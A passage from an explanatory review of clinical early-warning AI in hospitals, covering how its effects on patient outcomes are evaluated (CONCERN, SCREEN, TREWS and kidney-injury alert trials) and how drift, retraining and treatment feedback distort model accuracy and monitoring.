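A comparison group from the same period would address some of these problems. The evaluation of CHARTwatch, a Canadian early-warning system for patient deterioration, had one. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers compared 13,649 general-medicine admissions before and after the alerts began, and also tracked 8,470 admissions to specialist medical units that had no alerts. A hospital-wide improvement would show up in both groups, so the researchers could subtract it. The method fails if something else,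 such as staffing, changed only in general medicine, or if outcomes in the two groups were already following different trends.

Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor pairs a predictive model with rapid response teams. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, compared patients who triggered an alert with a comparison cohort. The risk of death within 30 days of an alert was 16% lower with the programme (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). Counting deaths for 30 days is better than counting only deaths before discharge, because sending dying patients home earlier doesn't improve the result. But the hospitals did not assign patients at random, so unmeasured differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap.

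A 2024 study at Stanford evaluated alerts from the Epic Deterioration Index with a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above and just below a threshold. When a patient's score crossed the threshold, nurses and doctors held a short structured meeting about the patient. If the threshold were 65, a patient whose score peaked at 66 would be hardly sicker than one whose score peaked at 64, but only the first would get a meeting. If outcomes change abruptly at the threshold, the meeting is the most likely reason.

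*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) compared patients just above and just below the alert threshold, using 963 of the 9,938 patients admitted to four general medicine units. At the threshold, alerts lowered the risk of an escalation (a rapid response activation, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) by 10.4 percentage points. Measured patient characteristics did not change abruptly at the threshold, which supports the comparison. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 20.1 points, so the true effect could be very small. The estimate also applies only to patients near the threshold, and much sicker patients might benefit more or less.

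The Stanford study counted rapid response activations as bad outcomes, whereas RWJBarnabas wanted more of them. Both choices make sense, since a ward meeting at Stanford may solve a problem before anyone needs to call the team. But if doctors became less likely to call the team because they had already met, activations would fall without patients benefiting. Deaths are harder to misinterpret, but the study's primary outcome did not include them.

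### A weak score with promising results

The Epic Deterioration Index did poorly when Edelson and colleagues compared how well six scores predicted death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. They used records from seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. The warning times in the table are for a high-risk threshold, which the researchers set so that each score had about the same specificity as a NEWS score of 7.

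| Score | Type | AUROC | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Machine learning | 0.895 | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | Points for vital signs | 0.831 | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Points for vital signs | 0.829 | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | Proprietary AI score | 0.828 | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Proprietary AI score | 0.808 | 1 hour |
| MEWS | Points for vital signs | 0.757 | 5 hours |

The researchers counted a deterioration with no alert as zero hours of warning, so the short warning times partly reflect missed cases. Even so, half the patients who deteriorated had an hour or less of warning from the Epic index. At this threshold, eCART detected 3,744 more deteriorations than the index and flagged 8,686 more patients, or about 2.3 more patients flagged for each additional deterioration detected.

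These results are consistent with the ones from New Jersey, because a mediocre score can still help a good team find very sick patients. Around a fifth of RWJBarnabas patients with scores in the red band died. The RWJBarnabas study can't show whether the programme needed the Epic index. NEWS is free and ranked patients better than the Epic index did at Yale. A hospital that sent NEWS alerts to the same team with the same training might do just as well, but nobody has reported that comparison.

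A high threshold also limits how early the alert can come. If the index performs in New Jersey as it did at Yale, many patients will cross 60 only shortly before they deteriorate. RWJBarnabas researchers are now studying patients whose scores are rising quickly, aiming to reach them sooner.

### Patients whose alerts staff confirm quickly

Some studies compare patients according to how staff responded to the alert. The best known of these evaluated TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis system, at five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for 6,877 patients with sepsis. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures are adjusted for measured differences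 between patients.

All these patients had an alert, so the study measures the effect of a quick response, not the effect of having the system. The patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed quickly may also have differed from the others to begin with. An alert is easy to confirm when the patient has a fever and an obvious chest infection, but an elderly patient with heart failure, vague confusion and no fever is harder to diagnose and may be more likely to die however quickly anyone responds.

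In this invented example, responding quickly makes no difference. Of 1,000 patients with clear signs of sepsis, 12% die, and staff confirm 80% of these patients' alerts within three hours. Of 1,000 with unclear signs, 20% die, and staff confirm 30% of their alerts in that time.

| | Clear signs | Unclear signs | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within 3 hours | 800 | 300 | 156 | 14.2% |
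| Not confirmed in time | 200 | 700 | 164 | 18.2% |

Quick confirmation appears to lower mortality by four percentage points, which is more than the TREWS study found. This is due to confounding, because the clarity of the patient's signs affects both the response and the outcome. Adjustment removes the confounding only if the record contains a good measure of clarity, and clinicians don't record their impression that a case looks odd as a number. A busy shift also confounds the comparison, because it delays both the confirmation and the rest of the patient's care.

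Confounding can also make a helpful alert seem useless or harmful if staff respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death. The 3.3-point difference could therefore be larger or smaller than the alert's true effect. Quick treatment of sepsis surely helps some patients, but the study doesn't measure how many of them needed an alert to get it.

### The CONCERN trial

Randomisation removes most of this confounding because patients get the alerts by chance rather than because of their condition. The most encouraging randomised result for ward patients comes from CONCERN, a machine-learning system that tracks how nurses document their work. A worried nurse tends to check on a patient more often and write more notes than the rules require. CONCERN turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon, updated hourly on a patient list that every nurse and doctor on the team can see. It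 doesn't page anyone or require a particular response.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems in the north-eastern United States. Staff in half the units saw the icon. The trial ran for a year at each system and included 60,893 hospital stays. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025 (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*).

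Patients died in 181 of 33,024 stays with the icon (0.55%) and in 265 of 27,869 stays without it (0.95%). After adjustment, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower with the icon (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). The average stay was also shorter, at 6.6 days compared with 7.2. But unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more frequent. The researchers see these transfers as part of the benefit, since earlier intensive care may save lives, but the transfers also use beds that other patients might need.

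NEJM Journal Watch calculates from the raw death rates that one death was avoided for every 250 patients treated. This slightly overstates the benefit, because the units without the icon included 12 intensive-care units and those with it only nine, and intensive-care patients are more likely to die. Applying the adjusted reduction to the death rate without the icon gives about one death avoided for every 300 patients, which would still be an excellent result for a simple visual alert.

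Three features of the analysis make the true effect uncertain:

- Patients moved between units with and without the icon. The researchers had planned to compare whole units but switched to individual patients, and they assigned each death to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. If a patient deteriorated on a ward with the icon and died in an intensive-care unit without it, the death counted against usual care.
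- The main analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. A patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer. Transfers were more common with the icon, so this could hide some deaths in that group. But even if every extra transferred patient had died, they would account for less than half of the difference. The rule also hid deaths after sepsis, which was more common without the icon.
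- The researchers excluded patients who had an order not to resuscitate before any of these events. If a red icon led doctors to discuss dying with patients earlier, more of those patients would have such an order, and their deaths would drop out of the icon group.

The exclusions are probably the most important of these. Fewer than 1% of the patients in the trial's analysis died, compared with 2.1% of the ward patients at Yale, so the trial's result depends on a fairly small part of all hospital deaths. An analysis that counted every death, by the unit where the patient was first admitted, would be more convincing. CONCERN is still good evidence that an alert can help, and better evidence than any before-and-after study, but a reduction of a third is probably an overestimate.

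### The SCREEN sepsis trial

SCREEN tested a much simpler alert, based on a fixed rule with no machine learning, at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. When a patient had at least two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours, the record alerted nurses and doctors. It then guided them through a sepsis assessment and recommended steps such as a lactate test, blood cultures, fluids and antibiotics.

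*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* describes a stepped-wedge design in which all 45 wards began with the alert in silent mode. The researchers then switched it on in five wards at a time, in random order, roughly every two months. Hospitals like this design because every ward eventually gets the system. Its weakness is that most of the data without alerts comes from the early months and most of the data with alerts from the later ones.

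The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, so the COVID-19 pandemic began partway through it. Critical Care Reviews reports that 11.8% of patients on wards with alerts had COVID-19 at admission, compared with 5.2% on wards without them. The researchers excluded data from periods when some wards were serving as intensive-care units.

Of 29,442 patients with alerts, 3.2% died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of 30,613 patients without alerts. After adjustment for the time period and other differences, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). The adjusted figure is the right one to use because the raw figures largely compare pandemic months with earlier ones. But the benefit appears only after adjustment, so a different statistical model could produce a noticeably different result.

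The changes in care also look too small to have saved so many lives. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% got intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see it and 6.8% when they couldn't. The share given new antibiotics rose from 72% to 81%. That is about 330 extra patients with early fluids and 370 with antibiotics, and many of them were probably the same people. The trial's estimate of one death avoided for every 206 patients screened implies about 143 lives saved. That would be one life for every two or three extra patients treated, which is hard to believe, though closer attention from nurses might have helped in other ways.

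With alerts, however, the adjusted odds were 24% higher for an emergency resuscitation call, 20% higher for starting dialysis or similar treatment, and 30% higher for a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, which antibiotics can bring on. Extra antibiotics could explain the infections. Deaths fell while resuscitation calls rose, which is odd and may mean that the adjustment didn't fully remove the effect of the pandemic. Fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, and new drug-resistant bacteria were also less common.

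### An alert that may have done harm

The clearest warning comes from a trial of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomised 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. A fixed rule triggered the alert based on blood levels of creatinine, a substance that builds up when the kidneys fail. For half the patients, a pop-up with a link to suggested tests appeared when a doctor or other prescriber opened the record.

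The alerts changed care slightly but did not improve outcomes. For example, 38.4% of patients with alerts had an order for intravenous fluids within 24 hours, compared with 34.8% of those without. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). The rule detected kidney injury correctly, but there is no proven treatment for the condition in general, so doctors who got the alert had little to offer patients.

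At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without them (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, the death rate was slightly lower with alerts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before alerts began at the sites where harm later appeared, the researchers had planned to compare hospitals. But they divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, which makes a chance finding more likely. Measured changes in care, such as extra fluids, did not explain the deaths.

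Nobody knows whether the alerts caused those deaths. But the trial's ethics boards had waived consent because they thought the pop-up was very unlikely to affect patients, and a before-and-after study at one hospital could easily have missed the problem. A hospital that introduces a similar alert can check for harm inexpensively by hiding it at first for a random half of patients and comparing deaths between the two groups.

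Results for kidney alerts also depend heavily on study design. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier non-randomised studies, seven of which reported better patient outcomes. The three earlier randomised trials were less favourable, and one found more dialysis among surgical patients with alerts. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies of 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, although kidney injury was less likely to get worse. Deterioration alerts may do better because doctors can often treat the problems these alerts find. Still, these results are a good reason to expect a randomised trial of the RWJBarnabas programme to find a smaller benefit than 18%.

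### Smaller and newer trials

Kosmidis and colleagues describe an earlier randomised trial of a machine-learning sepsis alert in two intensive-care units. The software phoned the charge nurse, while the control group was monitored with the hospital's existing rule-based detector. Mortality was 12.4 percentage points lower with the new system, and the average stay was 10.3 days instead of 13.0. The trial had only 142 patients, so it could detect only a very large difference and very likely overestimated the benefit.

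Alerts based on a single test can also work. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, a randomised trial, a model checked electrocardiograms for signs of high risk. The alerts reduced deaths overall. Among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms, those in the alert group received more intensive care, and 0.2% of them died of heart problems, against 2.4% of the others. The confidence interval for this reduction in heart deaths is very wide (44% to 99%) because there were few such deaths.

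*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes the plan for a stepped-wedge randomised trial of cardiac-arrest alerts. The team includes hospital doctors and employees of the Korean company VUNO. Like SCREEN, the trial will be vulnerable to changes over time, though it may not have to adjust for a pandemic.

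### The main studies compared

| System | Model | Design | Action triggered | Effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Deterioration Index, RWJBarnabas | Logistic regression | Before and after, 11 hospitals | Message to rapid response team | Odds of death in hospital 18% lower | No comparison group from the same period |
| Epic Deterioration Index, Stanford | Logistic regression | Regression discontinuity, 963 patients | Meeting of nurses and doctors | Escalations 10.4 points lower | Very imprecise; applies only near the threshold |
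| Advance Alert Monitor, Kaiser | Predictive model | Non-randomised comparison cohort | Rapid response team intervenes | Deaths within 30 days 16% lower | Groups may differ in unmeasured ways |
| TREWS | Machine learning | Quick against slow or no confirmation | Clinician evaluates for sepsis | Mortality 3.3 points lower | Clearer cases may get quicker responses |
| CONCERN | Machine learning | 74 units randomised | None fixed; coloured icon | Risk of death 36% lower | Exclusions after randomisation; patients changed units |
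| SCREEN | Fixed rule | Stepped wedge, 45 wards | Sepsis assessment and treatment | Risk of death 15% lower after adjustment, unchanged before it | Pandemic began mid-trial |
| Kidney-injury alert | Fixed rule | 6,030 patients randomised | Pop-up with suggested tests | No overall benefit; more deaths at two hospitals | Possible harm rests on a small subgroup |

The table doesn't show that machine learning works better than fixed rules, because no trial here compared the two on the same wards with the same response to an alert. CONCERN has the best randomised result, but it also tracks how worried the nurses are, which the other systems largely leave out.

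### Evidence for language-model agents

There is no evidence on whether the language-model agents described so far improve patient outcomes. ICUGuardian and Sentinel have run only on past data, and COMPOSER-LLM only in silent mode. Kosmidis and colleagues describe a study of the older COMPOSER model in use, which compared the outcomes of 6,217 sepsis patients with a forecast of what would have happened without the system. Any benefit from COMPOSER may not carry over to COMPOSER-LLM, because the language model changes which patients trigger an alert.

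Kosmidis and colleagues searched the literature up to June 2026 and included 15 studies in their review. Only one tested a system based on a large language model, and that system helped train 40 intensive-care nurses to design simulations. It did not monitor patients. The review covers only nursing research and doesn't include the CONCERN trial, so it may have missed other trials too.

A trial would have to be large to show whether an agent reduces deaths. SCREEN's sample size calculation required 65,250 patients to detect a fall in deaths from 3.13% to 2.46%, and the trial took almost two years. A hospital would probably want to replace the language model at least once in that time, and would then be testing two different agents. It could instead keep one version fixed for a shorter trial with a more common outcome, such as unplanned transfers to intensive care. But in CONCERN, these transfers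 rose while deaths fell, so transfers alone wouldn't show whether the agent was helping.

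## Drift, retraining and the effect of treatment on the data

A model that works well when a hospital introduces it can get worse over the years, even if nobody changes its code. Drift is any change in patients, treatments or record-keeping that alters how well the model performs. Hospitals often respond by retraining the model on newer records. But if staff have been acting on its alerts, those records show how patients fared after treatment, and a model retrained on them may rate the sickest patients as safe.

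### What can change

A hospital's mix of patients can change while the risk associated with any given combination of readings stays the same. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) call this covariate shift in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. For example, if a ward starts to take more people in their eighties, a model trained on younger patients must score combinations of readings that were rare in its training data. The outcome can also become more common, as flu does in winter.

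The link between signs and outcomes can also change, which is called concept drift. A new drug might halve the risk for patients with a particular set of readings, or a new guideline might change which of them get a diagnosis. The model then gives the wrong risk even for patients who resemble those in its training data.

Sometimes only the records change. For example, a laboratory might switch its HbA1c results from percentages to millimoles per mole, or triage nurses might get a new menu of complaints. Dolin's team counts changes in data collection as covariate shift, but in these cases the hospital needs to repair the data feed rather than retrain the model. A model retrained on the faulty data would fail once someone fixed the feed.

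The COVID-19 pandemic probably changed all of these at once. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the first wave changed the pattern of sepsis alerts at several hospitals, and one hospital temporarily turned its alerts off.

### Two emergency departments in Western Australia

Two studies from Perth measured drift by running models on years of real emergency visits in chronological order. Each model used information available at triage to estimate each patient's probability of needing admission. Adding up the probabilities gives a bed forecast, so three patients with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 would need 1.2 beds on average.

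Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on 133,814 visits to a general hospital in 2016 and 2017 and ran it unchanged on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Its average AUROC was 0.875, slightly better than the 0.860 on the original data. But its calibration error, the typical gap between predicted and actual admission rates, rose from 0.012 to 0.047. Its bed forecasts were off by an average of 7.4 beds a day, or about 12% of daily admissions.

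Retraining cut the bed error to 4.0 when done every six months and to 4.5 when done every three months, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All versions did worst in early 2022, during Western Australia's first major COVID-19 wave. Each retraining used all earlier records, so a sudden recent change had little influence on the retrained versions.

Drift was more severe at Perth Children's Hospital. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared nine retraining schedules with no retraining, using 409,307 visits from mid-2018 to mid-2024. The unchanged model's AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its daily bed error rose from 2.73 to 10.6. The 2024 error was more than a quarter of daily admissions, mainly because the model predicted too few. The table gives averages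 over the five years for six of the ten options.

| Retraining | AUROC | Daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

A hospital that checked only the AUROC would conclude that retraining every three years was as good as retraining every week, even though the three-year schedule more than doubled the bed error. The reported errors may also be smaller than those a bed manager would see each day. With about 190 visits a day, chance alone would make even a perfectly calibrated forecast wrong by three or four beds on a typical day, so the study's figures probably average out some of the daily variation.

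Monthly retraining was about as good as weekly retraining, but longer gaps made the forecasts worse. At the general hospital, retraining every three months was no better than every six. Each hospital therefore has to find its own schedule by testing different intervals on its past records. The computing takes little time, since one retraining of the children's model took about five minutes on four powerful processors. Staff spend far more time checking each new version.

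### Why calibration can fail while ranking holds

Many kinds of drift raise or lower every patient's risk without changing their order by risk, so they hardly affect the AUROC. Suppose a ward has three equally large groups of patients, and its model correctly predicts risks of 5%, 10% and 20% for them. A severe flu season then doubles the true risks to 10%, 20% and 40%, but the model's scores stay the same. The AUROC rises slightly, from 0.66 to 0.69.

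With an alert threshold of 15%, the middle group should now trigger alerts because its true risk is 20%, but its score is still 10%, so staff get no warning about these patients. Anyone reading the AUROC in a monthly report would think the model had improved. In this case the hospital could rescale the scores, which takes much less data than retraining the whole model.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven kidney-injury models over nine years. The models continued to rank patients well, but their predicted risks drifted away from the actual rates of kidney injury.

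### Fixed models, scheduled retraining and continual learning

A fixed model is the easiest to test because staff use the same version that researchers evaluated. Scotland's SPARRA score, which predicts a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission within a year, used the same formula from about 2012 to 2023. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, trained a newer version on 2014 data and found no significant loss of accuracy when they applied it to patients up to 2017. Each person's score still had to be recalculated regularly, because scores from the starting date became steadily less accurate as people aged and fell ill.

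Scheduled retraining gives staff time to test each version before release, but drift can begin the day after an update. The children's hospital study suggests retraining whenever the bed error passes a set limit, and perhaps at least once a month. Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland* describes AMUSE, a more elaborate method from SPARRA's developers that simulates possible episodes of drift to work out when an update is worth making.

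Continual learning, in which a model is updated repeatedly from new data while in use, could respond to drift fastest. One obstacle is the delay in obtaining labels, the recorded outcomes that the model is trained to predict. Labels are available the next day for a model that predicts deterioration within 24 hours, but only after a year for SPARRA.

Bad outcomes are also recorded before good ones, because a year without an emergency admission can be confirmed only when the year ends. Suppose 10 of 100 people will have an emergency admission within a year, and one of them has it in the first month. If the system updates after that month using only people whose outcome is known, it calculates a rate of 100% from that one person. If it counts the other 99 as not admitted, it calculates 1%. To get the correct rate of 10%, it must either wait or use statistical methods designed for incomplete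 follow-up.

An updated model can also lose accuracy on patterns it once handled well, a problem Guan and colleagues discuss as catastrophic forgetting. A model that updates nightly through the summer might become worse at recognising severe flu, and the risk is especially high for rare diseases. Developers can mix old cases into each update or limit how much the model's settings can change, but both measures slow the model's response to real change. The general hospital in Perth had this problem when its retrained models gave the 2022 wave too little weight.

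A model that updates every night is hard to validate. A hospital with four sepsis cases a day would need about 190 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 50%. Collecting them would take almost seven weeks, during which the model would have changed 47 times, so the result would be an average across versions that had since been replaced. Scheduled retraining with a test before each release is therefore better for most hospitals, regardless of who must approve an update.

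### How successful treatment misleads retraining

The Perth studies ran their models on old records, so nobody acted on the predictions. Newer data generally improved the models under those conditions, but it can make a model worse once staff treat patients because of an alert.

Suppose a group of patients with the same readings has a 60% risk of deteriorating without treatment, and treatment halves that risk. The original model, built before the alerts began, correctly estimates 60%. The alert threshold is 40%, so staff get alerts and treat the whole group, and 30% deteriorate. A new model trained on those records estimates their risk at 30%. It stops flagging such patients, treatment stops, and the risk returns to 60%. If the hospital keeps retraining on the latest period's data, the cycle repeats.

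| Period | Model's estimate | Flagged and treated? | Patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Yes | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | No | 60% |
| 3 | 60% | Yes | 30% |
| 4 | 30% | No | 60% |

With 100 such patients in each period, the original model would have led to 30 deteriorations per period. Retraining raises the average to 45, although each new model fits its training data perfectly. Keeping all the old data only delays the problem, because the combined rate falls to 37.5% after three periods of successful treatment and the alerts stop. Ruth Hale's record would help lower that rate because it shows alarming readings followed by no harm.

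Researchers call predictions "performative" when they change the outcomes they predict. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) summarises earlier mathematical work showing that repeated retraining settles on one stable model if the feedback is weak enough and several other conditions hold. Otherwise, retraining can fail to settle. A hard threshold makes that failure more likely because a small change in a patient's score can determine whether they are treated.

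A model can stabilise under repeated retraining and still lead to worse treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, retraining could settle at 30%, because that score prompts a milder treatment that leaves the patient's risk at 30%. The prediction is then correct, but the patient is worse off than with full treatment.

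### Simulated retraining in intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used records from about 130,000 intensive-care patients in New York and Boston to test the effect of retraining. In one simulation, they divided the Boston records into ten periods and trained a model to predict death. For a chosen share of the patients it correctly flagged, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival, as if the alert had saved the patient. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

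The model got worse even when alerts saved only 5% of the patients it had correctly flagged. After one retraining, the AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and specificity fell from 44% to 27% at a threshold set for 90% sensitivity. Among 1,000 patients who would survive, false alerts would rise from 560 to 730. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), the published version of the study, reports a relative loss of specificity of 9% to 39% after one retraining.

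These losses are surprisingly large for so few saved patients. They may result partly from another assumption in the simulation, that staff would neglect 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as safe, and that those patients would die. These deaths would be particularly damaging to a model's accuracy because the patients had low-risk patterns. How often this happens in real hospitals is unknown.

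Using one model can also make the data less reliable for training another. In New York, 404 of the 1,074 deaths in the training data followed kidney injury. Researchers simulated using a kidney-injury model to prevent some of those injuries, and therefore some of the deaths. A mortality model built afterwards lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. A hospital that never retrains its models could therefore still have this problem whenever it builds a new one.

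### Scotland's SPARRA score

Public Health Scotland calculates SPARRA scores every month for about 80% of Scotland's residents, and family doctors can use them to plan extra care. Liley and colleagues had to deal with this feedback when they built version 4, because their 2013–2018 records came from a period when doctors could already see version 3's scores.

Suppose version 3 gave high scores to people with repeated falls, and doctors responded with home visits that prevented some admissions. In the records used for version 4, falls would look less dangerous than they are. If version 4 then replaced version 3, these people would get lower scores and might lose the visits. The developers could not measure this effect because version 3 was available throughout Scotland, leaving no comparable group without it.

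The proposed solution is to give doctors the higher of the version 3 and version 4 scores. A person with a 60% risk under version 3 and 30% under version 4 would appear as 60%. This protects people whose risk looks low only because their doctors acted. But it also keeps old, high scores for people whose risk really has fallen, for instance because of a better drug, and it slightly reduces ranking accuracy and calibration.

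Version 4 appeared more accurate. The 50,000 people it ranked as highest risk included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission or die than version 3's top 50,000 did. Some of this advantage may be artificial, since every admission that doctors prevented because of version 3 made its predictions look wrong. Vallejos Group's page says that version 4 will soon replace version 3, but doesn't say whether doctors will get the higher score.

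### When a useful model looks worse

Treatment can distort the measured accuracy of a model that nobody has retrained. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this with a published model based on patient records. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's AUROC fell sharply, although its ability to identify patients who needed help had not changed.

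The first section's example of 1,000 ward patients shows why. If staff act on the alerts and prevent half of the 40 deteriorations that the system correctly predicted, its results get worse even though it sends the same alerts:

| | Nobody acts on alerts | Treatment prevents half the true cases |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 40 | 20 |
| False alerts | 95 | 115 |
| Missed patients | 10 | 10 |
| PPV | 30% | 15% |
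| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

A hospital that didn't know the reason might retrain the model or abandon it, and either could harm patients.

Ansari and colleagues correct for this by estimating how many cases treatment prevented. Suppose the alerts raise the share of patients who get treatment by 10 percentage points, and treatment prevents deterioration in one in five of those extra patients. That prevents 20 cases per 1,000 patients. Adding them back to the 20 observed true alerts restores the PPV to 40 out of 135, or 30%.

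The correction worked well in simulations, but its accuracy depends on the estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital wrongly believed that treatment helped two in five patients, it would add 40 cases and report a PPV of 44%, higher than the model ever achieved. The method also assumes that each patient gets one prediction, which isn't true of systems that rescore patients every 15 minutes. It further assumes that the model influences staff only through alerts, which isn't true if staff can always see a coloured icon.

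### When a harmful model looks accurate

The opposite error is more dangerous. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises. In their example, a hospital tries to reduce overtreatment of people with end-stage cancer by reserving radiotherapy for those a model expects to survive longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter survival on average, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefit most.

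Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive for six months whether or not they get radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive for six months with radiotherapy and 20 without it.

| | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 70 | 40 | 0.65 |
| Model decides | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |

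Under the policy, 20 fewer patients survive six months, but the AUROC rises because the gap between the groups has widened. Anyone monitoring accuracy would therefore conclude that the model was working well.

The proof covers a simple setting in which the model divides patients into two groups, and the hospital previously treated either everyone or nobody. Only one group's treatment changes, so a change in the AUROC shows whether that group is doing better or worse. For a ward alert that introduces a new treatment for high-risk patients, a falling AUROC means the treatment is helping and a rising one means it is doing harm. On real wards, other things change at the same time, so the rule is useful for questioning a good result but not for judging a particular system.

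Van Amsterdam's team also proves that a model with perfect calibration both before and after its introduction can't have improved anyone's outcome. Either it didn't change treatment, or it changed treatment only where treatment has no effect. In the earlier example, the original model estimated a 60% risk and only 30% of patients deteriorated, so the model appeared badly calibrated even though this was the result the hospital wanted.

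A hospital therefore also needs to know how treatment changed and what happened to patients. The researchers recommend randomly assigning groups of clinicians to work with or without the model and comparing their patients' outcomes. Another approach is to build models that estimate a patient's risk both with and without treatment. Such models need data from large trials, or records detailed enough to account for why only some patients got treatment.

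### Monitoring and its costs

Checking a model's inputs is fast because staff don't have to wait for outcomes. A sudden change in average HbA1c from 8 to 64 would reveal the laboratory's switch of units within a day. But input checks can produce constant warnings about harmless changes. At the general hospital in Perth, the shift in presenting complaints exceeded the usual limit for serious drift in all but one quarter over six years, while the unchanged model's average AUROC stayed above its starting level. Input checks also can't detect treatment feedback, because patients' readings before an alert may not have changed.

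Tests on outcomes are more important because they show whether performance has fallen. Dolin and colleagues propose setting a tolerance in advance, such as a five-point drop in sensitivity, and using a statistical test with a known rate of false alarms. If the test finds a larger drop, they propose further tests to look for the patient groups that account for it. This would clearly improve on occasional manual checks. The paper cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

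A hospital that runs monthly tests on many groups and measures will get false alarms unless it corrects for the number of tests. Even a statistically perfect test would show a drop in model performance when treatment prevents the predicted outcomes, so the hospital needs information about treatment to distinguish effective care from a failing model. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends that hospitals track which patients' care was influenced by a prediction. To do this, a hospital has to log each alert, what staff did in response and whether they would have done it anyway, which is hard to know.

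### Withholding alerts from some patients

The most reliable way to measure untreated risk is to withhold the score for a random group of patients, called a holdout set, and give them ordinary care. Developers can then retrain the model on that group alone. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that patients whom the model flagged but staff didn't treat are not a substitute. A nurse may have left a patient untreated because he looked well at the bedside, so such patients are probably healthier than their readings suggest.

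Patients in the holdout set lose any benefit of the alert. Suppose 1,000 patients a year belong to the group with a 60% untreated risk, and the hospital withholds alerts for 50 of them. About 15 more patients will deteriorate than if all had been treated. The hospital can then estimate the untreated risk from these 50 patients. The estimate will usually fall between 46% and 74%, which is above the 40% alert threshold, so a model retrained with it would still flag the group. If a badly retrained model stopped flagging anyone in the group for a year, about 300 more patients would deteriorate.

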